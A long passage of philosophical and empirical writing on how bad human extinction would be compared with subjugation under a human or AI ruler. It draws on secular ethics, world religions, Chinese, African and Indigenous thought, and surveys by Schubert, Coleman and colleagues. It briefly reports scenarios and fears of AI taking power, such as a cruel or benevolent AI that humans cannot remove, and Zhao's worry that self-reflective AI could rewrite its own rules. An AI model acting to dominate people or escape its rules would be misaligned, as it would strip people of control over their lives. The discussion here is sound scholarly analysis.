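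Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise, well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought it would be reasonable to resist them, and that a human who sided with them would have misunderstood what ethics is for. A successionist can reply that people once talked about loyalty to their race in the same way. Williams thought the cases differ because racists have to invent reasons for their prejudice, whereas "it's a human being" already works as a reason in almost everything we do. This argument may persuade people who already feel loyal to humanity, but it gives Page no reason to become loyal.

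### Four outcomes and three rankings

An example with invented numbers shows how these views change the order of outcomes. Suppose that extinction is instant and painless. In the other three outcomes, the same number of people live under a power they can't remove. "Mild subjugation" is rule by a human junta that bans politics but has little reach into private life. "Harsh subjugation" is rule by a cruel AI, and "benevolent rule" is rule by a kind one. Domination means how much of a person's life the ruler could interfere with at will, whether or not it does. The figures are averages per life:

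| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild subjugation | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Harsh subjugation | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Benevolent rule | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The total view subtracts suffering from happiness. The suffering-focused view does the same but counts suffering three times, which is an exchange rate of 3. The non-domination view subtracts both suffering and domination from happiness. (Pettit doesn't calculate like this, and other republicans might refuse to.)

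| Outcome | Total view | Suffering-focused view | Non-domination view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild subjugation | 2 | −6 | −1 |
| Harsh subjugation | −5 | −21 | −15 |
| Benevolent rule | 8 | 4 | −2 |

The total view ranks the four outcomes, from worst to best, as harsh subjugation, extinction, mild subjugation and benevolent rule. The suffering-focused view ranks mild subjugation as worse than extinction but otherwise keeps the same order. The non-domination view ranks extinction as the best of the four and benevolent rule as the second worst, because a kind AI with unlimited power dominates people more than a junta that can barely govern.

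All three views put harsh subjugation last, and none of them puts extinction there. They agree on little else about the order.

The rankings also depend on the weights. Mild subjugation ranks below extinction when the exchange rate for suffering is above 1.5, and benevolent rule does when it is above 5. On the non-domination view, halving the weight of domination would produce the same ranking as the total view. Two people who share a theory can therefore rank the outcomes differently if one gives slightly more weight to suffering or domination.

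## How religious and non-Western traditions judge the end or displacement of humanity

The arguments so far come mostly from secular philosophers, but most people belong to a religion. Christians and Muslims alone make up about 57% of humanity, according to figures the philosopher Eric Sampson uses. Both religions teach that God will one day end the present world. Believers who expect this may have less reason to dread the end of humanity, depending on who causes it and what happens to the dead.

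### An end brought about by God

In mainstream Christian and Islamic teaching, God will raise the dead, judge them and send them to heaven or hell. The end of the world in this teaching isn't human extinction as defined here, because people will exist after it. A Christian who believes this may think permanent extinction is impossible. But that is a belief about likelihood, and the same Christian could still think it would be terrible for an AI to kill everyone alive.

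Both religions also leave the timing of the end to God. The Quran teaches that only God knows when the Hour will come. It also teaches that killing one innocent person is like killing all of humanity. In a saying attributed to Muhammad, a believer who is holding a palm sapling when the Hour arrives should plant it if he can. So a Muslim engineer who released a dangerous AI could hardly justify it by saying that the world was going to end anyway.

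During the Cold War, Christians disagreed about whether nuclear war could be part of God's plan. Hal Lindsey's bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) matched biblical prophecies to a coming world war. In *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985), the Harvard theologian Gordon Kaufman objected that a nuclear holocaust would be a purely human act. In the traditional story God brings history to its goal, whereas a nuclear war would just stop it. Kaufman worried that people might feel less responsible if they accepted such a war as God's will or trusted God to prevent it, and his argument applies equally well to AI.

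For many believers, though, the worst outcome is hell. The Gospels and the Quran both suggest that damnation is worse than not existing. Jesus tells his disciples not to fear those who can kill only the body, and says it would have been better for the man who betrays him never to have been born. In the Quran, the unbeliever on the Day of Judgment wishes he were dust.

Theologians have disagreed about whether a miserable existence is better than none. Augustine argued in *On Free Choice of the Will* that it is. Thomas Aquinas thought the damned could reasonably prefer not to exist, because that would end their misery. Their disagreement resembles the secular dispute over whether extinction would be worse than permanent captivity.

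Some Christians and Muslims do not believe in endless torment. The American theologian David Bentley Hart argues that God will eventually save everyone, and Christians known as annihilationists think the damned cease to exist. In fourteenth-century Damascus, Ibn Taymiyya argued that hell would end, and Taqi al-Din al-Subki wrote a refutation.

Beliefs about who is saved could affect how a believer ranks the outcomes of AI. Someone who thinks only the faithful escape an endless hell could consider an AI that talked a billion people out of their faith worse than one that killed a billion believers. A believer who expects God to save everyone would not have that reason to rank the loss of faith as worse.

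### The hell dilemma

Sampson, of Purdue University, argues that secular longtermists should take hell seriously even though they don't believe in it. He describes a "religious catastrophe" in which trillions of people or more spend eternity in hell, or something like it, because they rejected the true religion. He argues that this would be far worse than extinction, which can destroy only a finite amount of value because the universe will one day be unable to support life, whereas the loss from an eternal hell would be infinite.

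Sampson then argues that a religious catastrophe is about as probable as the risks longtermists already work on. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 19% accepted or leaned towards theism. If a third of them believe in hell, that is roughly 6% of a very sceptical profession. Sampson concludes that longtermists must either devote resources to preventing religious catastrophe, for example by giving money to missionaries, or stop working on other risks where that work has a similar or lower expected value.

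This argument is weakest where it infers how probable a belief is from how many people hold it. Philosophers may believe in hell because their parents did, in which case their numbers add little evidence. Sampson also points out that nearly 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but religious people are presumably more likely to choose that field. Still, his argument doesn't need a figure as high as 6%. To dismiss it as too improbable, a longtermist would have to be almost certain that no religion of this kind is true, and few philosophical arguments justify that much confidence.

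Sampson considers several objections. Some people say that a good God would not send anyone to hell, and he replies that they can't be certain of this. Annihilationists believe that the damned cease to exist, and he replies that everyone who ceases to exist still loses an eternity of happiness. Others compare his argument to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. Sampson agrees that people may be entitled to ignore tiny probabilities, but he doesn't think the probability in his argument is tiny.

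A harder objection is that many religions threaten infinite punishment, so the stakes are equal whichever one a person supports. Sampson replies by comparing two lottery tickets, one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of infinite bliss and the other with a 1 in 3 chance. Both have infinite expected value, but nobody would be indifferent between them. He recommends that longtermists divide their resources among religions in proportion to how probable each one is.

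But unlike lottery tickets, religions can interfere with one another. Suppose a longtermist gives a 5% probability to a form of Christianity in which only Christians escape hell, and a 4% probability to a form of Islam in which only Muslims do. Converting a Muslim to Christianity would lower his chance of going to hell from 5% to 4%. If hell is infinitely bad, even this small reduction is infinitely valuable, but with slightly different guesses, converting him could raise his risk instead. Nobody could check the results to find out which had happened, whereas an AI safety researcher can at least test whether a shutdown mechanism works.

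Sampson's argument also raises a doubt about whether human survival is good, which his conclusion doesn't address. The philosopher Kenneth Himma argued in 2010 that Christians who believe most people are damned have a strong moral reason not to have children. If they are right about hell, more people would go there with each additional century of human history. More people might also go to heaven, but a longtermist who counts the good of heaven and the harm of hell as infinite can't subtract one from the other to decide whether survival is good.

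Some people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe can avoid the dilemma. A contractualist, for example, can object to a 1 in 10 risk of 8 billion violent deaths without multiplying a probability by the value of an enormous future. Sampson's probability estimates also don't affect a ranking of outcomes by badness alone. An atheist who thinks hell is a myth can still agree that it would be worse than extinction if it were real.

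### Chinese philosophers and displacement by machines

In late 2017 the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation with a China centre, began bringing Chinese philosophers and AI scientists together to discuss how machines might change humanity. Seventeen thinkers contributed to the resulting book, *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2020). Its editor, Bing Song, claims in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that people in China have panicked much less about existential risk from AI than people in the West. She thinks this is probably because Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't place human beings above everything else.

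Song develops the claim in *Context and Inquiry*, her introduction to the English edition. In classical Chinese thought, humans stand between heaven and earth and flourish by following the order they share with both. The eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai called heaven his father, earth his mother and all other things his companions. Li Chenyang, a contributor, suggests that Confucians could count AI among these "things", and might give it a higher moral standing if it could make ethical decisions. Daoist religion has immortals who are more capable than ordinary people. Another contributor, Gai Fei, speculates that superintelligent machines could join them as "Digital Celestials" and help humans towards transcendence. Song adds that all three traditions treat change as normal, so a future unlike the present seems less alarming.

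But some of her contributors are very alarmed. The Confucian scholar Gan Chunsong is horrified by the prospect of conscious robots, because they might choose their own goals and use their superior abilities to protect those goals. He also fears what AI and biotechnology could do to childbirth and kinship. Song says Confucians seem to be the most worried group, though she counts Confucianism among the traditions that are supposed to have a calming effect.

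Confucians also have a reason to fear displacement that doesn't depend on placing humans above nature. They see a person as first of all somebody's child, parent or sibling, with duties to ancestors and descendants. Mencius said that the worst way to fail one's parents is to have no children. A follower of Mencius would presumably object even to a painless, voluntary extinction, because it would end every family line.

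Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is an even clearer counterexample. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) argues that AI will become dangerous through self-consciousness rather than ability, because a machine that could reflect on its own system could rewrite its rules. *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI policy, is devoted to a long essay by Zhao on the risks of superintelligence.

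Zhao thinks human-centred thinking is part of the problem. As Song explains Zhao's view, people are so determined to affirm their autonomy that they may keep advancing technology until it destroys them. Zhao wants to stop the development of any AI that could reflect on itself. So rejecting the idea that humans are masters of the universe can make a philosopher more afraid of AI.

According to Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhao goes further in his 2022 book on AI, warning that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence and proposing that such systems contain self-destruct mechanisms. He also thinks that only a *Tianxia* ("all under heaven") system, a world order that excludes nobody, could manage the risks of technology. Its global authority would restrict dangerous activities, though Caplan might consider such an authority more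 dangerous than the risks it is meant to reduce.

Daoism doesn't clearly support a relaxed attitude to humanity's replacement either. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, tells of a dying man whose friend wonders whether he will next become a rat's liver or an insect's arm. People who thought of their species this way might accept its replacement calmly. But the same book criticises a celebrated horse trainer whose branding, bridling and drilling kill more than half of his horses. A Daoist could object in much the same way to a benevolent AI that organised human life. Robin Wang, who writes on Daoism in Song's collection, would welcome AI that brought people closer to the Dao, or Way, but thinks AI that alienated humans from the natural world or annihilated them would conflict with it.

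The calm that Song describes may also reflect doubt that displacement will happen more than a view of how bad it would be. She reports that many Chinese philosophers aren't convinced that machines will become more intelligent than humans. Her comparison between China and the West is also an impression rather than a poll finding. In Coleman and colleagues' small online samples, almost equal proportions of Chinese and American participants called extinction bad, which gives no sign that the traditions Song describes make it seem less bad.

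More recent Chinese work uses the word "existential" in a sense that could mislead readers used to Ord or Bostrom. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe superintelligence as an existential "spherical risk", an idea based on the work of the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. They mean that it could transform how humans exist, which could happen without anybody dying. They want to move beyond an opposition between humans and machines and propose ethical contracts between the two. But even with this less human-centred language, they firmly want to avoid losing control. When a conflict arises, their system would suspend it and refer it to people, who keep the final decision.

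### Buddhism and the end of suffering

The Buddha taught that craving causes suffering and that suffering ends when craving does. Many Buddhists deny that painless extinction would solve the problem of suffering, though some secular thinkers who give suffering special weight see it as a solution. The most traditional Buddhist reason is that the dead are reborn as humans, animals, spirits or gods, possibly in other worlds, so killing every human would not free anyone from suffering. Early texts describe worlds that perish and form again over immense periods while their inhabitants are reborn elsewhere.

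For Buddhists, human extinction would also remove a rare opportunity. They value human life because it gives beings an especially good chance of awakening. In their view, animals suffer too much to seek it, and gods are too comfortable. In one early text, the Buddha compares the chance of being born human to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, will put its head through a yoke drifting on the ocean.

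In a story from the Buddhist monastic code, the Buddha taught some monks to contemplate the foulness of the body, and many of them became so disgusted that they killed themselves or asked someone to kill them. He responded with a rule that expels any monk who kills a human being or encourages someone to die. Buddhist teaching also holds that craving causes suffering, and it counts the desire for non-existence, including a longing for everything to end, as a form of craving.

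In Mahayana Buddhism, the main form in East Asia, compassion gives people another reason to remain in the world. Song explains that a bodhisattva is committed to freeing all sentient beings from the cycle of rebirth, not to escaping it alone. Emptying the Earth would not finish that work while any being anywhere still suffered.

These reasons depend on rebirth to different degrees. The British writer Stephen Batchelor, a former monk, thinks Buddhists can practise without believing in it. A Buddhist who thought death was the end would have to admit that extinction ends human suffering. The prohibition on killing would still rule out a massacre, but it wouldn't rule out people ceasing to have children. Buddhism honours celibate monks and nuns, so it can hardly treat childlessness as wrong in itself. Confucian critics in China attacked Buddhist monks for failing to continue their family lines.

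Buddhists also disagree about whether machines that replaced humanity could be conscious. Liu Fenghe, who writes from a Buddhist perspective in Song's collection, insists that machines can never have independent consciousness, which would mean that these successors could not attain awakening. In a conversation with scientists published in 1992, the Dalai Lama said he couldn't rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer if the conditions were right. If that happened, the machines might be able to seek awakening, and beings who had once been human might be reborn among them.

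### Ancestors and descendants in African thought

In much African thought, the end of humanity would also harm the dead. The Kenyan philosopher and priest John Mbiti used the term "living-dead" for ancestors whom people still remember by name. They remain members of the family and depend on descendants to remember them. If a disaster left no descendants, the living-dead would lose their place in the community.

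The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu wrote in 1994 that the most pressing duty people owe their ancestors is to look after the land for those who come later. He thought a traditional African would be baffled by the Western debate over whether the unborn have rights. Contractualists disagree about whether people who may never exist can object to anything, but in Wiredu's account the living also answer to their ancestors, who expect the family to continue.

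African philosophers disagree about how far into the future this concern extends. In *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969), Mbiti claimed that traditional African thought has hardly any concept of a long-term future and no idea of history moving towards an end of the world. If Mbiti is right, people asked about permanent extinction would be judging something their tradition never discussed. Kwame Gyekye rejected the claim, arguing that the Akan people of Ghana do have a concept of a distant future.

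Thaddeus Metz draws on African ethics to argue against programming machines to produce the greatest total wellbeing ("African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility", in *African Values, Ethics, and Technology*, Okyere-Manu, 2021). He says that many sub-Saharan thinkers base human dignity either on vital force, an energy that comes from God and is strongest in humans, or on a person's relationships with others, and that neither depends on how happy the person is.

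Metz gives an example in which powerful foreign countries enslave a small African people and make them extract minerals for the foreigners' economies. He thinks an autonomous weapon should side with the enslaved people however many foreigners benefit, whereas a utilitarian might have to approve of the enslavement if enough did. He cites the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which lists rights of whole peoples alongside those of individuals and includes a people's right to resist domination. On this view, subjugating one people is a grave wrong in itself, even if the rest of humanity thrives. Metz doesn't say whether it would be worse than extinction.

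Metz also defends the principle "family first", under which a household robot should save its owner's mother before a visitor. If the same partiality applies to peoples, two groups could share every moral principle and still rank catastrophes differently, because each could reasonably dread the loss of its own people most. A survey would record this as a disagreement about outcomes.

Metz wants arguments that people elsewhere can accept, so he doesn't try to settle what dignity consists in. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, criticises his wider refusal to base morality on claims about what exists. She argues that Metz himself derives moral status from properties that persons have, and asks whether he is really rejecting only African metaphysics. The dispute matters for extinction because ending the ancestors' line harms them if they exist, but the harm is much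 less clear if talk of ancestors is really about memory and gratitude.

### Worlds that have already ended

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher from the United States, questions the assumption that the worst catastrophe must lie in the future. In *Climate Change an Unprecedentedly Old Catastrophe* (2019), he writes that Indigenous peoples of North America have already lived through at least one ecological catastrophe caused by humans. In the nineteenth century, the United States forced some Potawatomi people to move about 1,000 miles from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adapt quickly to an unfamiliar climate and ecosystem.

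In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), Whyte also describes how his ancestors' societies lost their seasonal system of government. Among the Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, different institutions took charge at different times of year. Settlers claimed their land, tried to end this system and dismissed women's leadership. Whyte thinks those ancestors would have regarded his own time as a dystopia. He quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse".

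Whyte is writing about climate change, but his argument also applies to lists of AI outcomes. The definition of near-extinction requires enough survivors to recover, but doesn't specify what they recover. A people might regain its numbers after a catastrophe without regaining its land, language or laws. Whyte reports that, for many Indigenous peoples, losing local access to an important plant or animal is comparable to the extinction of that species. By the same reasoning, the end of a people's way of life could be a total loss for its members even if it barely affected the world's population. An AI that served most of humanity well but made a few hundred small languages useless might cause such losses, which the usual list doesn't include.

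This doesn't show that extinction would be no worse. Whyte describes a "spiraling" experience of time, in which people ask what their ancestors would make of the present and how they can become good ancestors themselves. Such a conversation needs someone alive to take part in it. Indigenous survival also supports the earlier point that life under oppression can be worth living, since many communities have spent generations under colonial rule working to recover what they lost. (The people whom colonisation killed can't give their opinion.)

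Some Indigenous thinkers warn of an end for everyone. In *The Falling Sky* (2013), the Yanomami shaman Davi Kopenawa says that shamans hold up the sky, and that when the last of them dies it will fall on Indigenous and white people alike. Someone who shared his belief that the destruction of one people leads to the destruction of all would have no reason to rank the two outcomes separately.

### What believers say in surveys

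Beliefs about the end of the world are common enough to affect national survey results. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 American adults, 39% said humanity is living in the end times. Pew had earlier asked Muslims in 23 countries whether the Mahdi, a redeemer many of them associate with the last days, would return in their lifetime. At least half said yes in nine countries, including Afghanistan (83%) and Turkey (68%).

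People who believe they are living in the end times may care less about the long-term future, and there is some evidence for this on climate change. In Pew's survey of Americans, 51% of those who held this belief called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of those who didn't. But religious Americans are also more likely to be Republicans, which could explain much of the gap. And a person who expects Christ to return soon may think a ruined planet would be dreadful but doubt that there is time for it to happen.

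Beliefs about the afterlife seem to matter less. The preprint *Focused on the Future or Preoccupied by the Present?* reports a study of a representative sample of 1,100 Americans. The researchers expected afterlife beliefs to predict moral concern for future generations but found no significant link, whether the beliefs centred on God, a cosmic or spiritual process, or a secular idea. A simple analysis of a sample this size would detect a correlation of 0.1 about nine times in ten, so any overall link is probably weak. But a sample of Americans includes few Buddhists and hardly anyone who honours ancestors in the way Mbiti described.

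A general concern for those who come after us predicted moral concern for future generations, but the link was significantly weaker when the question was framed as a trade-off against people alive today. A grandmother who prays for her descendants may think it would be a calamity if there were none, and still want the government to spend its money on the local hospital.

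## Experiments on how bad people think human extinction would be

Someone who wants the government to put the local hospital first may still think human extinction would be the worst thing that could happen. Researchers therefore have to ask about extinction directly, as a few psychologists have. Most of their participants call extinction bad and consider it worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. But most don't share Parfit's view that losing those survivors too would be a greater loss than the deaths of everyone else.

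### Bad or not bad

Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 78% said it would be bad. Fewer said so in Coleman and colleagues' two American samples (69% and 66%), perhaps partly because those participants could also answer "neither good nor bad". When the second of these samples rated badness from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"), 74% answered above the midpoint, including some who hadn't chosen the word "bad".

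Schubert and his colleagues also asked their American participants what the future would be like if humanity survived. On average, participants expected it to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future considered extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51, which is high for two survey questions. People who thought that adding a happy person improves the world were also more likely to call extinction bad, but that correlation was much weaker (0.22). The average participant was close to neutral on that claim, which the total utilitarian case against extinction depends on.

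These correlations don't show what causes what, since people who are fond of humanity may be more hopeful about its future. But they may complicate comparisons between countries. If people in one country are gloomier about the future, fewer of them may call extinction bad, even if they have the same values as people elsewhere.

### Eighty per cent or everyone

The same researchers tested Parfit's prediction about peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, to make it more plausible that humanity could recover.

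Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, the death of 80% of people, and the death of everyone. In the British control group of 257 people, 83% ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst. The researchers asked only this 83% which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Just 23% of them chose the difference between 80% and 100%, and the researchers describe this group as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

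Other participants saw one of four variations:

- In the zebra version, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers expected people to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, and so to think more about the species. They chose zebras because, unlike pigs or dogs, zebras could disappear without much effect on people.
- In the sterilisation version, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children.
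- In the reminder version, a short text asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. It said that humanity could recover from a catastrophe with survivors and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died.
- In the utopia version, humanity went on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone died. If 80% died, the population first recovered to its original size.

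The researchers ran all five versions in Britain, with 1,251 people, and again in the United States, with 855. The percentages in this table's "second step" columns include only people who produced the expected ranking.

| Version | Britain: expected ranking | Britain: second step greater | US: expected ranking | US: second step greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 83% | 23% | 88% | 19% |
| Zebras | 90% | 44% | 92% | 35% |
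| Sterilisation | 83% | 47% | 92% | 29% |
| Reminder | 78% | 50% | 83% | 39% |
| Utopia | 87% | 77% | 90% | 67% |

Every variation increased the share who chose the second step, though the increase in the American sterilisation group narrowly missed statistical significance. These results leave out people who gave some other ranking, but the pattern remains if they count as not finding extinction uniquely bad. The British figures are then 19% in the control group and 67% in the utopia group.

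### Why extinction comes last anyway

A person can rank extinction as the worst of the three outcomes just by counting deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the catastrophe with survivors kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. By that count, the difference between no catastrophe and a catastrophe with survivors is four times as large as the difference between that catastrophe and extinction. A total utilitarian who thinks mainly about the next ten million years would give the same ranking for a very different reason. So even when more than 80% of people agree on the ranking, they may disagree about what makes extinction bad.

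Schubert and his colleagues think most people choose the first step because they feel strongly for the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterilisation versions fit the first part of this explanation, and the reminder version fits the second. But half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans who read the reminder still thought the first step was greater, so forgetting about the future can't be the whole reason. Some of these people may hold something like a person-affecting view.

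Others may doubt that the survivors would recover. As the calculation for Parfit's wars showed, even someone who values the long future enormously should think the first step is greater if recovery is unlikely. The utopia version guaranteed that humanity would recover, but the control version left this open. In a 2018 talk about the experiments, Schubert accepted that doubts about recovery might partly explain the control group's answers. The rise from 23% to 77% therefore can't be due only to how good the future was.

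Besides promising an end to sadness, the utopia version told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. In his talk, Schubert called this a very strong manipulation and said that a weaker one might not have persuaded as many people. When an audience member asked whether the team had tried drawing attention to suffering instead, he said they hadn't considered it.

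A version of the experiment with a bad future would be especially useful for studying views on AI. For example, 80% of people could die and the survivors' descendants could live forever under a cruel AI they can't remove. Opinions about extinction closely followed expectations of the future, so far fewer people would probably choose the second step. Some might even consider this outcome worse than extinction.

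A minority already seem to doubt that extinction is worst. The researchers repeated the control and utopia versions with 196 students at the University of Oxford. In the control group, only 66% of students gave the expected ranking, compared with 85% in the utopia group. In his talk, Schubert said he wouldn't read much into unexpected rankings, because online surveys always produce some answers that are hard to understand. That seems reasonable for a tenth of an online sample. But the researchers assigned the students to groups at random, so careless students should have been about equally common in both. Some students in the control group presumably thought that a world of grieving survivors would be worse than an empty one, and a promise of utopia would have removed that reason. (Among the students who gave the expected ranking, 37% chose the second step in the control group and 77% did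 in the utopia group.)

People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that more people might come to this view if they thought carefully. They may be right, but doing well on puzzles doesn't show that someone has thought about ethics, and many philosophers have thought about extinction for years and still reject Parfit's conclusion.

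The answers were very different among people who had made preventing such catastrophes their main cause. The researchers recruited 71 of them through the effective altruism movement's newsletter and social media groups about existential risk. Of the 28 in the control group who gave the expected ranking, 24 (86%) chose the second step. The researchers think this judgement may be a key reason people devote themselves to the cause. Involvement in the cause could also lead people to this judgement, since those who spend years in these groups hear Parfit's argument many times. Either way, the people who write most about extinction from AI are a poor guide to what others think is bad about it.

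### What people think would be lost

Coleman and colleagues asked their first American sample to rate the strength of various reasons why extinction might be good or bad. Participants most strongly endorsed three reasons for thinking it bad: all human progress would be lost, we would fail in our duty to protect future generations, and the people dying would suffer pain (the only one of the three that concerns the victims).

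This can fit with the finding that people focus on immediate deaths, because a list of reasons works much like the reminder in the earlier experiments. It mentions progress and future generations to people who might not have thought of them. Many participants probably care about the continuation of humanity but don't think of it when they picture billions of people dying.

Some people may care about humanity's long-term continuation for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, participants compared two histories with the same total number of people and the same happiness. In one, a million people are alive at any time for 300,000 years. In the other, a billion people are alive at any time for 300 years. A total utilitarian should be indifferent between the two, but participants preferred the longer history.

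That preference fits Frick's view of why humanity should survive. The researchers suspect that people find their own lives more meaningful when they know humanity will continue for a long time, which is close to Scheffler's claim, and they planned to test this in a second study. Another possible explanation is that participants might imagine their own descendants dying in an extinction 300 years from now, whereas it is hard to feel much about a particular person 300,000 years away. This was a first study, so it needs repeating.

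How bad people think extinction would be also depends on how much they care about the distant future. In *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues developed a seven-item questionnaire through six studies with 4,878 participants. Its items include "Positively influencing the long term future is a key moral priority of our time." People with higher scores judged extinction more negatively, even when they were thinking about a distant future. This is unsurprising, since someone who didn't mind extinction would have little reason to agree with such statements. But it suggests that concern about extinction is part of a wider outlook, which could be more common in some countries than in others.

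### Americans and Chinese participants

Coleman and colleagues' comparison is the most direct evidence on whether people in different countries think extinction is equally bad. About seven in ten participants in each country called it bad.

Participants also estimated how likely extinction was. The median estimate was 15% in China and 5% in the United States. The researchers had expected lower estimates from China, because some earlier work suggested that people in collectivist societies worry less about technological risks and are more optimistic about the future. Participants then said how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to be the highest priority of governments and society. The medians were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Most participants in both countries (71% in the United States and 64% in China) set this threshold above their own estimate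 of the risk.

Neither difference between the countries was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that people in the two countries agree. If the two populations had identical views about likelihood, a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear about one time in ten, so chance could explain it, but a real difference remains quite possible. The close match on badness is also uncertain. Even if these had been random samples, the share of people who call extinction bad could plausibly be anywhere from nine percentage points lower in China than in the United States to eleven points higher.

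The samples were not random, and they differed in more than nationality. The Americans came from one online platform in July 2022 and the Chinese participants from another in February 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had made AI a much bigger topic. The Americans estimated the chance of extinction "in the next 100 years", while the Chinese participants estimated the chance "this century". Of the 202 people recruited in China, 59 failed an attention check, compared with 13 of the 198 recruited in the United States. It made sense to exclude them, but the 143 remaining Chinese participants may be unusually patient or conscientious, and the views of those excluded are unknown.

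The Chinese participants also answered far fewer questions. Only Americans rated the reasons extinction would be bad, so participants in the two countries could have called it bad for different reasons. For example, a Chinese participant might have been thinking of the end of her family line, as Mencius would, while an American might have been thinking of the loss of science. The researchers also didn't ask the Chinese participants to compare extinction with a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

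The similar answers are some evidence against a sharp divide between the two countries over whether extinction is bad. But none of these questions about badness tied extinction to AI or compared it with subjugation, so the answers are no evidence that people in either country consider extinction the worst outcome of AI.

### From badness to priority

Of the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' first sample, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. The median participant guessed that 2% of global income is currently spent on this and thought the share should be 11%. And 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the highest priority of governments and society.

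But 71% of the same people gave answers that implied extinction was too unlikely to be the highest priority. The two groups must overlap, so at least a third of the sample contradicted themselves. It is easy to agree with a statement about saving humanity when you don't have to choose between that and other uses of the money.

The second American sample had to make a choice. These 251 people ranked eight issues from most important (1) to least important (8), with these average ranks:

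| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

Extinction placed sixth by average rank, but participants disagreed about it more than about any other issue. The standard deviation of its ranks, a measure of how spread out they are, was 2.73, compared with about 2.3 if people had ranked it at random. The spread was this large because many people put extinction near the bottom, while a sizeable minority put it near the top.

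The researchers then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants started with a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. They said how likely it would have to be for preventing it to be society's highest priority, then answered the same question about a disaster that threatened the whole world. The researchers hoped that considering the smaller disaster first would make participants notice how much larger the other one was.

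Suppose a participant chose a threshold of 10% for the city, which amounts to 100,000 deaths on average. A risk of about 0.001% to 8 billion people would cause the same average number of deaths, so a consistent participant would choose a threshold for extinction thousands of times lower. But the median threshold for extinction was 9.5% among participants who had considered the city, compared with 20% among those who hadn't. Considering the city also had no detectable effect on how participants would divide resources between preventing extinction and five other issues, such as healthcare and education.

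In the second experiment, 568 Americans either went straight to the questions or first spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event, such as a deadly volcanic eruption, by the size of its consequences. Of those who took the training, 85% solved at least two of three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction. The trained group's thresholds and priorities didn't differ significantly from those of the untrained group, but its median estimate of the risk was 5%, compared with 12%. The training therefore increased the share of people whose own answers implied that extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority.

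Neither intervention changed people's priorities, and Coleman and colleagues think these may be relatively fixed. However, their control groups cast some doubt on this. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction), the average American slightly favoured extinction prevention in the first experiment (0.54) and slightly favoured the alternatives in the second (−0.68). The experiments took place two months apart, on the same platform, and used the same five issues, so something else about the surveys apparently affected people's priorities. One difference is that participants in the first had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, whereas those in the second had just estimated how likely extinction was.

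People's priorities are therefore weak evidence of how bad they think extinction would be. These priorities may also reflect concern for people who are suffering now, or doubts about whether anyone knows how to reduce the risk. The researchers didn't examine either explanation in detail.

### Survival as a principle in seven countries

Surveys of moral principles cover more of the world. *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 3,619 people in the United States, France, Japan, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. Between November 2024 and January 2025, participants rated twelve principles about what people alive today owe to future generations, on a scale scored from 0 ("highly inappropriate") to 6 ("very appropriate").

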